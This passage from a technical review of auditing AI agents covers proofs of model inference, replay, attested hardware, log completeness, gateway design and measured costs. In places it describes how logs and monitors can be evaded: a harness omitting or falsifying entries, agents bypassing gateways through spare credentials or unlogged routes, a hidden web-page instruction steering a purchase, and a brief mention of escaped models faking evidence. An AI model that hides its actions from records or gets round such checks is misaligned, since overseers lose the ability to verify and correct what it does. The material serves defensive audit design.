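An agent's output also depends on its tools. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) covers a whole multi-step GPT-2 transcript, including tool results. A model generates text one token at a time, but once the text is finished, a single pass can compute the model's choice at every position, because each choice depends only on earlier tokens. zkAgent proves that this pass was computed correctly. For tool results, it adds proofs that a particular program ran correctly or that a particular website sent the data.

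Claims about larger models need more caution. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey, reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, proved inference for a 13-billion-parameter model and that zkPyTorch proved Llama-3 8B one token at a time. But Gailly and colleagues say that zkLLM covers only certain components of inference, such as softmax. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) claims that its framework can support the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, but supporting a model's operations is a weaker claim than proving its complete answers. The full-answer results for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 are better evidence of what firms could use.

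*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a client outsources Llama 2-70B inference while storing 179 megabytes instead of the model's 140 gigabytes. This helps a client check its own provider, but an auditor who arrives a year later needs evidence that the client can pass on.

Some agent systems don't prove inference at all. In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the agent sends its prompt to a remote model service, and the system proves where the reply came from and that the agent's own code handled it correctly. The proof would still hold if the service swapped in a smaller model, because the reply would still come from the right address. Zhou describes the system as proving the model's entire computation, which is a stronger guarantee than it gives.

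### Replay

An auditor can also check a model's output by running the same model on the same input and comparing the results. This needs no circuit, but the auditor sees the input and output and must have access to the same version of the model. If the provider has withdrawn that version by the time a dispute arises, nobody can repeat the computation.

The auditor also needs the complete input. Firm B's signature covers only the offer, although Zhou treats it as enough to make the input trustworthy. The prompt also contains A's instructions and perhaps notes from the agent's memory, which B never saw. A could change those until the model gives the recorded answer, unless A committed to the whole prompt at the time.

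Language models are harder to replay than the deterministic software that PeerReview checks, because the same input can produce different answers. Part of this variation is deliberate randomness, which the operator can switch off. The rest arises because computers round decimals after each step of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, and a graphics processor may change the order between runs. A small difference can make the model choose a different word, and everything after that word may differ too.

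*EigenAI* (2026) controls these sources of variation so that an auditor can demand an exact match. According to Zhou, it produced identical results every time on fixed types of processor. *LLM-42* (2026) makes only selected requests repeatable, such as those that may need an audit. *ReplayAudit* (2026) applied exact replay to training and reproduced all 2,100 steps it tested when fine-tuning (further training) models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. That result comes from training under controlled conditions and may not carry over to agents, which usually call models that someone else hosts.

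Other methods tolerate small differences. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's tokens with those from a trusted run and can detect a wrongly configured model from batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Because this method checks the batch as a whole, it can't show whether the model wrote a particular 20-token acceptance. A more sensitive version compares the model's internal values and can detect problems from a single token, but the provider has to record those values. *IMMACULATE* (2026) combines tolerance for small differences with cryptographic proof. It describes proof of exact execution as infeasible with ordinary arithmetic, so the provider instead proves, for a sample of requests, how far its results are from the claimed model's.

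### How closely models repeat themselves

Zhou measured how often nine models from seven providers repeated their own answers. He used 100 prompts of six types, with ten runs per prompt and deliberate randomness turned off, and made 15,120 comparisons. The main score, CharMatch, is the share of character positions at which two outputs match, so identical outputs score 1.

| Model | Average CharMatch between its own runs |
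|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The highest score is 5.8 times the lowest. Outputs from different models scored 0.114 on average, so even Kimi K2.5's outputs resembled each other slightly more than outputs from different models did. Of the four lowest scorers, all but DeepSeek V3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem internally before they answer.

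The ranking may reflect hosting as much as the models themselves. Zhou reached all of them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers, and the study can't separate a model's own variability from changes in the hardware behind it. The number of calls is also unclear, because nine models, 100 prompts and ten runs make 9,000 calls, but the paper gives 5,400.

CharMatch is a crude test for a purchase. "We accept your offer at 12 euros" has 32 characters, and changing 12 to 14 alters only one of them, so the score is 0.97. Zhou suggests a pass mark of 0.98 for code but only 0.10 for prose, so the message with the wrong price would easily pass as prose. Adding "OK, " to the front of the correct message could make it fail, because every character would shift. Zhou combines CharMatch with three other similarity measures, but for a business deal the auditor should compare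 the price and quantity exactly.

### What 100 successful checks establish

Suppose the auditor replays n prompts and every output passes. Zhou calculates how often a substituted model could still give a different answer. If it fails the comparison on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it passes all n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor picks a small probability α and rules out any p that would make this result less likely than α. The largest fraction that remains, ε, satisfies

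```
(1 − ε)^n = α,    so    ε = 1 − α^(1/n)
```

Zhou writes the result as ε ≤ 1 − α^(1/n). With α = 0.05 and n = 100:

```
ε = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 1 − 0.9705 = 0.0295
```

After 100 successful checks, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the substitute would fail on at most about 3 per cent of prompts. Zhou's table uses a stricter α of 0.01, which raises the bound to 4.5 per cent. If A's agent handles 1,000 requests a month, the 3 per cent bound allows about 30 wrong answers, and the disputed order could be among them. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 successful checks.

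The formula is correct, but its assumptions are hard to meet. The auditor must choose the prompts independently and at random from the agent's real work. If the provider can recognise test prompts, it can run the proper model on those and a cheaper one on the rest. Picking past requests from the log avoids this if the log is complete and the provider can't change the recorded answers.

Every check also has to pass, which may be difficult for an honest provider. If the genuine model fails 1 per cent of comparisons by chance, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing all 100. At the CharMatch pass mark that worked best in Zhou's study, 0.146, the rate of rejecting genuine repeats and the rate of accepting another model's output add up to about 43 per cent. Kimi K2.5 averaged only 0.169 when its outputs were compared with each other, so it would probably fail many checks even when the provider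 is honest. A lower pass mark would reduce these failures but let more substitutes through. The bound is most useful for models that produce almost identical output each time.

Zhou also proposes a small zero-knowledge proof for cases where the auditor shouldn't see the texts. It proves that the original and replayed outputs match closely enough, without revealing either. But it doesn't prove that the declared model produced the replayed output, so the auditor has to trust whoever ran the replay. Only the auditor it was made for can rely on the proof, so it would be of little use as evidence in court.

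### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs a program out of reach of the machine's owner. To show which model it ran, the provider would use it as follows:

1. The processor loads the model and its software into the protected area and computes their hash.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one for the expected model and software.

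This signed report is called an attestation. The model runs with its ordinary arithmetic, and the auditor doesn't need to rerun it. To connect a particular order to the model, the protected program must also sign the hashes of its input and output.

In return, the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences. The consultancy noze's review *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the declared protection of Nvidia's H100 processor excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A provider that wants to cheat could attempt such an attack because it has the machine in its own building. An attestation also covers only what runs inside the protected area. If A's harness runs outside, it can change the order after the model produces it.

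Zhou notes that most services agents use to call models don't offer attestation. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares attested hardware, cryptographic proofs and repeated execution, and finds none of them sufficient for agents that depend on such services. According to the paper, attested hardware suits agents that run open models themselves, and cryptographic proofs suit an agent's smaller components. In a dispute like the one over the parts order, the firms could already prove the spending check and the log entries, but proving a large model's answer would be much harder.

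### Chains with one unverifiable agent

Orders often pass through several agents. Suppose A's planning agent forecasts demand and asks for 500 parts, the buying agent chooses firm B, and a negotiating agent agrees on the price. The auditor can replay the buying and negotiating agents but not the planning agent. According to Zhou's chain theorem, the auditor then can't verify that any later output came from a legitimate process that began with the manager, even if every later agent passes its own check.

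Zhou's proof starts from the possibility that the planning agent ran the wrong model and signed the output. Replaying the buying agent shows that it handled the request for 500 parts correctly, but not that the right planning model would have requested 500. The same uncertainty applies to the negotiating agent and every agent after it. A missing record has a similar effect, because the auditor no longer knows what input to replay.

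The result is true, but it follows almost directly from Zhou's definition of verifying a chain, and it's easy to read too much into it. The later checks are still useful, because if the buying and negotiating agents pass, the auditor knows to look for the fault in the planning agent or its data. The theorem also assumes a single line of agents, each depending on the one before. If the negotiating agent instead takes its price limit from the manager's grant, the planning agent can't affect that limit.

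The chain can also recover if a manager checks the forecast against stock records and approves 500 parts. The later agents then act on the manager's decision, and the auditor can start from it. Zhou recommends such checkpoints and suggests putting the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain and the others at the end. A checkpoint seems the better remedy for a planning agent, because a model that always gives the same output for the same input may still be worse at forecasting.

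Even if the auditor can replay every agent, the uncertainty adds up. With five agents and a 3 per cent bound for each, up to 15 per cent of orders could contain at least one wrong step.

### A correct computation of a bad decision

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) objects that a proof of inference shows that a model's answer was computed correctly but doesn't show that the answer is true. If a model invents a delivery date, the proof will still be valid because the model did produce that date. Basu instead checks agents' claims against signed records of their tool calls.

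Replay and attested hardware have the same limit. If a hidden instruction on a web page leads the buying agent to accept 14 euros, as in the earlier example, the proof still verifies, the hardware reports the right model, and a replay produces the same acceptance. But if A kept the full prompt, an investigator can remove the hidden instruction and run the model again. If the agent refuses 14 euros in repeated runs, the instruction was probably the cause.

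## Why an intact log can still be incomplete

Suppose firm B's owners forbid its selling agent to offer parts below 12 euros and ask an auditor whether the agent obeyed in March. B gives the auditor a signed hash chain, whose latest hash it deposited with an outside party every evening. All the signatures and links are valid, and the log contains no offer below 12 euros. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent obeyed, and Zhao proves that no further checking of that log would settle the question.

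### Three possible verdicts

An auditor first needs a claim that records could settle, which "our agent is safe" is not. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. B's claim might be that every offer its selling agent sent in March obeyed the current floor-price rule. There are three possible verdicts:

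- contradicted: the records establish that at least one offer broke the rule;
- supported: the records show that they captured every offer, and every offer obeyed the rule;
- undecidable: the records establish neither, and the auditor names what is missing.

The proof assumes that the audited party, here the selling agent and the team that runs it, writes and signs its own log. This party may leave out actions, but it never records one it didn't take. The proof also assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway that another team runs, are outside the audited party's control and accurately record whatever passes through them. A history is everything that happened in the period, including what each party wrote down. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only for true claims and "contradicted" only for false ones.

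If two histories leave the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule must return the same verdict for both because it uses only the records. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

### The offer that B never logged

In the parts order, B's agent offers 500 parts at 12 euros and A accepts. Suppose B's agent then offers A another 500 parts at 11 euros, A doesn't reply, and B's harness never logs the second offer.

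```
            B's agent sends                B's log contains
history 1   offer at 12                    offer at 12
history 2   offer at 12, offer at 11       offer at 12
```

B's claim is true in the first history and false in the second. An auditor who reads only B's log sees the same entries, hashes and signatures either way, so the verdict is "undecidable".

Whatever happened in March, the agent could have sent one more forbidden offer that the harness left out. If no independent record would show that offer, a sound rule can never return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of B's own entries don't help, because an offer that was never logged doesn't affect them. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, since the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry.

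Anchoring still makes cheating harder, because the harness has to leave out an awkward offer before B lodges that day's hash, when B may not know there will be an audit. But an intruder, a dishonest team or a software fault can still cause such an omission. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness falsify 28 records as it wrote them, and its own hash chain verified for all 28.

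Firm A could settle the question if it kept the second offer with B's signature on it. But the auditor would have to know to ask A, and the agent may have made similar offers to firms the auditor has never heard of.

### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao uses an invented case in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. The auditable version of this claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must fall within a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before the email was sent. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

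| Email | What the records show | Verdict on that email |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | All three records agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server has a person's approval | Meets the policy |
| tx-23 | The agent logged a click in its chat window; the gateway delivered the email; the server has no grant for it | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
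| Fourth email | The gateway recorded it; the agent's log has no entry; the server has no matching grant | Undecidable |

An agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies, but it contains three emails and the email gateway's log shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness doesn't log. Someone may instead have removed the entry and rebuilt the chain, which could go undetected because nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint. A person could also have used the agent's email account. The gateway recorded only the account, so its log doesn't show who sent the fourth email. It would if the gateway also recorded which program sent each email.

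The email tx-23 contradicts the claim about March even if every other record is missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor would have to match every delivery to a grant and also know that no email could leave the firm without passing the gateway. An auditor therefore learns more about the claim from finding one violation than from checking a thousand entries and finding nothing wrong.

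Contradicting a claim can also require a complete record. The violation in tx-23 is that no one issued a grant, so the auditor has to know that the server's log has no gaps for the period when someone could have issued one. A breach of B's floor price is easier to prove, because a signed offer at 11 euros breaks the rule even if other records are missing.

These verdicts are stricter than those of an ordinary audit. Financial auditors test samples and ignore errors too small to matter, but Zhao deliberately excludes both practices. An auditor could ask 50 of B's customers for every offer they received in March. If none was below 12 euros, B's claim would be more credible but still undecidable in Zhao's sense.

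### Approvals that cover the price

A complete log can still fail to show what a person approved. Suppose firm A requires a manager to approve the price of every order, and the log has an entry that reads "order from firm B: approved". The entry would be the same whether the manager saw a price of 12 euros or 14. An auditor can't support the claim that the manager approved the actual price unless an independent record ties the approval to the details that determine the action's effect, here the price and quantity. Programmers call these details the action's arguments. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier framework that Zhao helped write, gives the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

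The record of the click for tx-23 is also weak because the agent's own interface wrote it. An agent that can record approvals of its own actions can record one that nobody gave.

Software can block an action whose arguments don't match its approval. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, a protected call needs an unused permit that matches its exact operation and arguments. A permit for 500 parts at 12 euros wouldn't allow an order at 14 euros or a second order at 12. A call uses up its permit even if the call fails. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties an approval to the circumstances in which someone gave it. If a person approves the payment of an invoice and the firm then blocks that vendor, the approval is no longer valid.

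Asking a manager to approve every call separately may lead to worse decisions, because people who see hundreds of requests tend to accept whatever the machine proposes. Zhao therefore accepts one approval for a defined batch. The manager's 6,500-euro grant in the parts order works similarly and is sufficient if A's policy sets only a spending limit. None of these records shows what the person understood. The server logged the approval for tx-19 four seconds before the gateway delivered the email, and the person may never have opened the attachment.

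### What happens when the assumptions fail

The assumption that the audited party never invents entries is doubtful, since the escaped OpenAI models tried to fake evidence as well as delete it. Dropping the assumption doesn't help B's claim, because it only adds histories that could have produced the same log, but it does weaken the verdict "contradicted". In the email case, the agent's own entry is the evidence that the agent, rather than a colleague using its account, sent tx-23. If the team can invent entries, that colleague could have sent the email by hand and written an entry attributing it to the agent.

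A second record also helps here if the auditor checks each record against the other. An entry found only in the gateway's record points to an omission, and an entry found only in the agent's log points to an invention. Dai and colleagues apply this check to harnesses, using a separate ledger that records everything passed between the harness and the model, every process the harness starts and every file it changes. The ledger still has gaps. For example, the harness never sends the last tool result of a run back to the model, so if the harness falsifies that result, the ledger may contain nothing to compare it with except a code showing whether the process succeeded.

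The second writer may also collude with the first. In the email case, different teams run the agent, the gateway and the authorisation server, but all three teams belong to the same firm. This separation may satisfy the firm's board, but an outsider has to trust the management not to tell all three teams to collude. For their ledger, Dai and colleagues rely on the model provider, which keeps a copy of every call. The operator can't alter that copy.

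*PeerReview* has the same limit, since it can detect only faults that affect at least one honest machine. Its designers consider this acceptable because a fault that no honest machine can observe makes little practical difference to the network. Such a fault can still matter in an audit, because if the agents of A and B both leave a cash deal out of their logs, the tax office loses money even though neither firm is deceived.

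Finally, some actions may bypass the gateway. *ZeroGate* (2026) lists retries, spare credentials, direct calls to a service and background programs among the routes a gateway has to cover. Such routes are easy to miss. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway inside an operating system for agents, withdraws an earlier claim that the gateway covered all 123 paths. It now counts 59 paths from agents to the system, 43 of which go through the gateway.

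A log described as complete can still omit actions. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its evidence as "complete by construction" because the system records every decision it makes. An action that never reaches the system leaves no record because the system makes no decision about it.

### Where a second record can come from

| Second record | Whom the auditor must trust | What it can miss |
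|---|---|---|
| The other side's log | The firms that received the agent's messages | Messages to firms that keep no log, collude or are unknown to the auditor |
| A gateway the agent can't avoid | Whoever runs the gateway | Routes that nobody found, and changes the operator makes to the gateway |
| An attested gateway | The chip's maker and the gateway's code | Agents that the operator runs on other machines |

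Firm A's log is the only one of these that doesn't require the auditor to trust B or its equipment. But such a log covers only the agent's dealings with firms that keep one. If an agent avoids every service that issues receipts, its owner sees an empty log and, as Figuera points out, can't tell whether the agent was idle or busy elsewhere. Search results can also be incomplete. A transparency log that holds twenty matching receipts could return ten, and all ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests that the log sign a statement that its answer is complete, that owners download the whole log, or that services send each receipt to several independent logs.

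A gateway can cover dealings with every firm if the agent has no other way out. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three ways to achieve this. The weakest is to scan the agent's configuration for built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's. A better one is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to keep all passwords and keys on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has no credentials to log in with. *ZeroGate* recommends testing the setup by trying a direct call with the agent's own credentials, then switching the gateway off and checking that nothing gets through. Such tests find only the routes that someone thinks to try. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) reports 11 bypasses, all on routes excluded from its guarantee, which also doesn't cover undeclared outside channels.

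B could still change the gateway's software. Attested hardware, which signs a hash of the program it runs, can reveal this. *Airlock* (2026) puts the attestation in the first entry of the gateway's hash chain and ties it to the key that signs the chain, so an outsider can tell which software wrote the log. It anchors the record of each new encrypted web connection before opening the connection, so a crash can't leave a connection without a record. To save space, it combines the reads and writes of an open file into one entry, which means an auditor can't recover the individual operations.

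The attestation covers only one machine, so B could run a second copy of its selling agent on an ordinary server with no gateway. The scheme in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) has a similar gap. It attaches an attestation to each response to show that the response passed a safety check. The recipient can verify this, but learns nothing about responses sent to other people.

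B can close most of this gap by keeping the only key for signing offers inside the attested gateway and telling customers that unsigned offers don't bind it. A second copy of the agent could still send A an unsigned offer of parts at 11 euros, but A would have no reason to rely on it. If the key never left the gateway and the gateway logged each offer before signing it, the auditor could support the narrower claim that every signed offer in March was at 12 euros or more.

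## Measured costs in time, storage and money

With these tools, firm B's gateway has to log every offer before signing it, and firm A has to check the signature, the certificate and perhaps a proof about a hidden spending limit. In published measurements, adding an event to a hash-linked log takes tens of microseconds (millionths of a second), and making and checking a BBS proof takes tens of milliseconds (thousandths). Proving what a language model with billions of parameters computed seems to take minutes or more. Many firms probably spend more on things these benchmarks don't measure, such as staff time for approving certificates and storage for old prompts.

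### Logging an event

Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the Flight Recorder as they added its features one at a time. A Python prototype on a single Apple computer logged 10,000 artificial events of eight kinds, such as file edits and database queries. They repeated the test 30 times.

| Version | Median time per event | 99% of events take at most | Bytes per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 31 µs | 272 |
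| Structured fields in a compact format | 6.0 µs | 10 µs | 476 |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 77 µs | 477 |
| With a Merkle tree for every 100 events | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| With a signed blockchain transaction for every 100 events | 47.6 µs | 30 ms | 512 |

The system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes to plain logging. They describe their final figure of 48 microseconds as the added time, but it is the total.

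The hash chain accounts for most of the time, adding 42 microseconds. Most of that was probably spent on bookkeeping rather than hashing, since Fujie and Suzuki, who benchmarked credential formats on four machines, needed at most 3 microseconds to hash a 256-byte message in Python. A recorder written in a faster programming language might avoid much of the bookkeeping time. Most of the extra storage comes from the structured fields, which hold details such as who approved an action.

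The median doesn't reflect the time it takes to close a batch. One event in every 100 waits about 30 milliseconds while the recorder builds the tree, then prepares and signs a transaction. If the recorder handles events one at a time, the average is about 350 microseconds per event, seven times the median. A production system could close batches in the background, as the designers suggest, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

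The team also replayed 38 events from real coding agents. A plain log took 2.4 microseconds per event, and the full system added about 14. The real events were faster to log because fewer of their fields were filled in. None of them involved delegation or human approval, which matter most in a dispute between firms. The team also didn't encrypt payloads in its tests, so a firm that wants to reveal entries one at a time will have somewhat more overhead.

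Signing every record takes longer than signing once per batch. Zhou measured 448 microseconds to sign a ledger record and write it to a database, with a Rust program on an Apple M2 computer. In a live test with agents, the same step took about 1.3 milliseconds. Checking a record is faster, as an auditor's computer could verify 100,000 records in 3.46 seconds.

### Batch size, fees and the unprotected interval

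To find the cost of posting a root, Bindschaedler and colleagues made 100 postings on a test version of Base, a secondary network that settles on Ethereum. Each used about 91,800 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work. The team then assumed a price of 30 billionths of an ether per unit on Ethereum, a price 3,000 times lower on a secondary network, and 2,500 dollars per ether:

```
Ethereum:            91,800 × 0.00000003    × 2,500 = 6.885 dollars
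secondary network:   91,800 × 0.00000000001 × 2,500 = 0.0023 dollars
```

The team measured the amount of gas used and projected the dollar figures from it. The secondary network is 3,000 times cheaper in these projections only because the team assumed a gas price 3,000 times lower.

Larger batches need fewer postings, but they leave recent events open to rewriting for longer. For 100,000 events arriving once a second, the choices are:

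| Events per batch | Unprotected for up to | Postings | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 50 | 50 seconds | 2,000 | $13,770 | $4.59 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 500 | 8 minutes | 200 | $1,377 | $0.46 |
| 1,000 | 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

Halving the unprotected interval doubles the cost. On the secondary network, even the shortest interval in the table costs about 23 dollars for more than a day of continuous activity, so a firm has little reason to accept a long interval.

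The intervals assume a steady stream of events, which purchasing agents are unlikely to produce. If firm B's agent logs one event a minute, a batch of 100 takes an hour and forty minutes to fill, and the offer at 12 euros could be open to tampering until then. The recorder could instead close each batch after 100 seconds, even if it held fewer than 100 events. That would make at most 864 postings a day, which would cost about 2 dollars on the secondary network or 5,950 dollars on Ethereum.

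Posting once on Ethereum would cost B about 7 dollars, which is little for a 6,000-euro order but far too much for an agent that buys information for a few cents at a time. B could instead send A a signed digest without paying a blockchain fee. A standard signature of the kind B would need took between 0.02 and 0.11 milliseconds on Fujie and Suzuki's machines. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed only the blockchain version, so their figures show that blockchain anchoring can be cheap but not that it is the cheapest option.

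### Checking grants and credentials

Before B accepts an order, it has to check the chain of certificates behind A's agent. Zhou measured 66 microseconds for a chain with two signatures and 164 for one with five, or about 33 microseconds per delegation step. His headline figure of 97 microseconds for a basic check corresponds to about three signatures. Hashing the agent's list of tools adds 5 microseconds for 10 tools and 52 for 100. Long delegation chains therefore take very little computing time to check, though people may find them hard to follow.

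Certificates that let an agent hide some fields take far longer to process. For a BBS certificate with 16 fields, of which the agent revealed six, Zhou measured 14.7 milliseconds to make the proof and 13.8 to check it. That check takes 142 times as long as the basic one. Checking a BBS certificate with every field visible still took 12.3 milliseconds, so a firm that has adopted BBS saves little checking time by showing everything.

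Salted hashes are much cheaper. Fujie and Suzuki compared three formats in the same task, which was to issue a credential with 20 fields, show five of them and check the result. The formats were SD-JWT VC, which applies SD-JWT to credentials; mdoc, designed for identity documents on phones; and the W3C's credential format. On a rented cloud machine, the median times in milliseconds were:

| Format | Issue | Show | Check | Bytes sent |
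|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-JWT VC | 0.147 | under 0.001 | 0.141 | 1,878 |
| mdoc | 0.122 | 0.004 | 0.128 | 1,561 |
| W3C, signed again by the holder | 0.191 | 0.134 | 0.212 | 1,549 |
| W3C, keeping the issuer's signature | 3.367 | 1.807 | 1.668 | 1,246 |

In the first W3C method (third row), the holder picks five fields and signs them again, so the checker sees the holder's signature instead of the issuer's. If a bank had certified A's spending limit, B would have to trust A's statement of the limit. The second W3C method (fourth row) keeps the issuer's signature, as SD-JWT VC and mdoc do, but takes about 23 times as long as SD-JWT VC overall.

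The W3C format is slower mainly because the software first converts the credential into a standard form that preserves its meaning. It does this six times in one exchange of the faster kind. Conversion takes longer for more complex credentials. One conversion of a sample in a widely used education format took 1.6 milliseconds, 34 times as long as for a simple credential. When Fujie and Suzuki substituted a simpler method that mostly sorts the field names, checking took about as long as for SD-JWT VC.

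SD-JWT also remains much faster than BBS when the holder uses a new copy for each checker to avoid linkability. Issuing, showing and checking an SD-JWT VC took 0.18 milliseconds in total on an Apple M1 Ultra, while Zhou's BBS proof took 28.5 milliseconds to create and check on an Apple M2. The software and the number of fields differed, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about 160 times. BBS is worth the extra time mainly if the issuer might help checkers trace the holder, which using new copies can't prevent.

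Credentials in the CSD-JWT format of Buldini and colleagues take up less space than SD-JWT credentials but take longer to issue. For a credential with 100 fields, they found that a presentation was 93 per cent smaller than with SD-JWT when the holder revealed one field, and 27 per cent smaller when the holder revealed them all. Storage fell by up to 46 per cent. Issuing a credential with 100 fields took only a few milliseconds on a fast desktop processor.

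These savings depend on having many fields. SD-JWT stores a 32-byte hash and a salt of at least 16 bytes for each field, while CSD-JWT stores a 32-byte witness for each field and one 32-byte accumulator:

```
SD-JWT     48 × N bytes
CSD-JWT    32 × N + 32 bytes
saving     16 × (N − 2) bytes
```

Buldini and colleagues give the saving as twice this, which doesn't follow from the sizes they list. With those sizes, the saving could be at most a third, so the measured 46 per cent probably comes partly from how SD-JWT encodes its list of hashes as text. For A's four-field purchase record, the formula gives a saving of 32 bytes. The format makes more sense for the small devices its designers had in mind. They ran part of their tests on a chip with 256 kilobytes of working memory.

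### Proving a computation

The time needed to make a zero-knowledge proof depends mainly on how many equations the circuit contains. Zhou timed his proof that an original output and a replayed one match closely enough. For texts of 1,024 characters, the circuit had 19,238 equations and the proof took 174 milliseconds to make. For 4,096 characters, the circuit had about 73,000 equations and the proof took 750 milliseconds. Checking the proof took 1.3 milliseconds at either length.

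Both proofs took roughly 10 microseconds per equation, which gives a rough estimate of the time larger proofs would take. Proving that none of A's 10,000 orders last year exceeded 10,000 euros takes about half a billion equations with an ordinary hash function. If the time kept growing in proportion, a computer like Zhou's would need about an hour and a half. It could take longer, because a circuit of that size may not fit in 16 gigabytes of memory, or much less time with a hash function designed for circuits. An hour or two would be acceptable for an annual audit, but too long for a seller to wait before accepting an order.

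Proving a language model's answer is even harder. For a model with 7 billion parameters, Zhou gives a circuit size of about 10 billion equations and a proving time of about 120 seconds. At the speed of his own prover, that many equations would take more than a day, so proving them in 120 seconds would require much faster hardware or a different kind of proof. Zhou didn't measure the 120 seconds himself but attributes it to *Binding Agent ID*, which doesn't prove a remote model's computation. The figure is therefore weak evidence that anyone can prove such an answer in two minutes.

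His claim that his own proof is 690 times faster compares two different statements, since his covers only the match between two texts.

### A budget for 1,000 events

Suppose firm A's agents produce 1,000 events in a day. The time for each kind of protection, if every event needed it, would be:

| Protection for every event | Time for 1,000 events |
|---|---|
| Plain log | 0.02 seconds |
| Flight Recorder, without closing batches | 0.048 seconds |
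| Flight Recorder, closing ten batches while the agents wait | 0.35 seconds |
| Basic certificate check | 0.1 seconds |
| Signed ledger record | 0.45 seconds in a benchmark, 1.3 in a live test |
| BBS proof and check | 28.5 seconds |
| Zero-knowledge comparison of two 1,024-character texts | about 3 minutes |
| Proof of a 7-billion-parameter model's answer, at 120 seconds each | 33 hours |

The BBS figure is 1,000 times the sum of 14.66 and 13.80 milliseconds. It is about 600 times the logging time, but few firms would need a BBS proof for every event. A's agent makes one when it shows a certificate to someone, perhaps once per supplier, and its other events need only the log. With 50 showings in the day, the proofs and checks would take 1.4 seconds. The log would take up about half a megabyte, and its ten postings would cost 2 cents on a secondary network or 69 dollars on Ethereum.

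These rows come from different programs on different computers, so small differences between them mean little. Fujie and Suzuki found that the same code ran about five times faster on their fastest machine than on their slowest. On one machine, signing in Python took 3.3 times as long with one release of a cryptographic library as with another, but on a second machine the release made no difference. Of the two fastest formats, mdoc was 10 to 28 per cent faster than SD-JWT VC, depending on the machine, but on one machine the runs varied too much to tell which was faster.

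A twofold or threefold gap between teams could therefore disappear on other equipment, but a 600-fold gap is very unlikely to. A literature review that Fujie and Suzuki cite also supports the BBS figures. It found that checking a closely related proof takes about 12 milliseconds. The Flight Recorder and Zhou's ledger have no such outside support, because only their own designers tested them in these studies. Those designers had good reason to make their code fast, but they may also have chosen workloads that suit it.

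### Why the overhead looks like 0.02 per cent

Zhou reports that his whole system adds less than 0.02 per cent to the running time of a group of agents. He tested it on a research assistant in which a coordinator and four specialist agents made seven controlled tool calls per run. Over 90 runs with a commercial AI model, the checks and ledger records took about 10 milliseconds out of 59.8 seconds.

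The percentage is small mostly because the model is slow. Each call accounted for about 8.5 seconds of the run, compared with 1.4 milliseconds for checking and logging. The same 1.4 milliseconds would add 3 per cent to a 50-millisecond tool call and 28 per cent to a 5-millisecond database lookup. Creating and checking a BBS proof for every call would take 20 times as long as all the steps Zhou included, but would still add only about 0.3 per cent to the research assistant's running time.

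A firm with many agents also has to consider the load on its own computers. The agents spend most of their time waiting for a model that runs elsewhere, but all their records may go to one ledger. If 10,000 agents each make a call every 8.5 seconds, the ledger receives nearly 1,200 calls a second. At 1.4 milliseconds per call, one processor core could handle about 700 a second, so the firm would need at least two cores. With a BBS proof and check for every call, it would need more than 30.

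The 10-millisecond figure also excludes replay, which runs the model again and is the most expensive check in Zhou's design. Zhou argues that fully checking an unrestricted agent takes at least as much computing as the original work, so a firm that replayed everything would roughly double its model bill. Replaying a random 1 per cent of calls would add about 1 per cent to the bill, which is at least 50 times the advertised overhead.

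### Staff, lookups and old prompts

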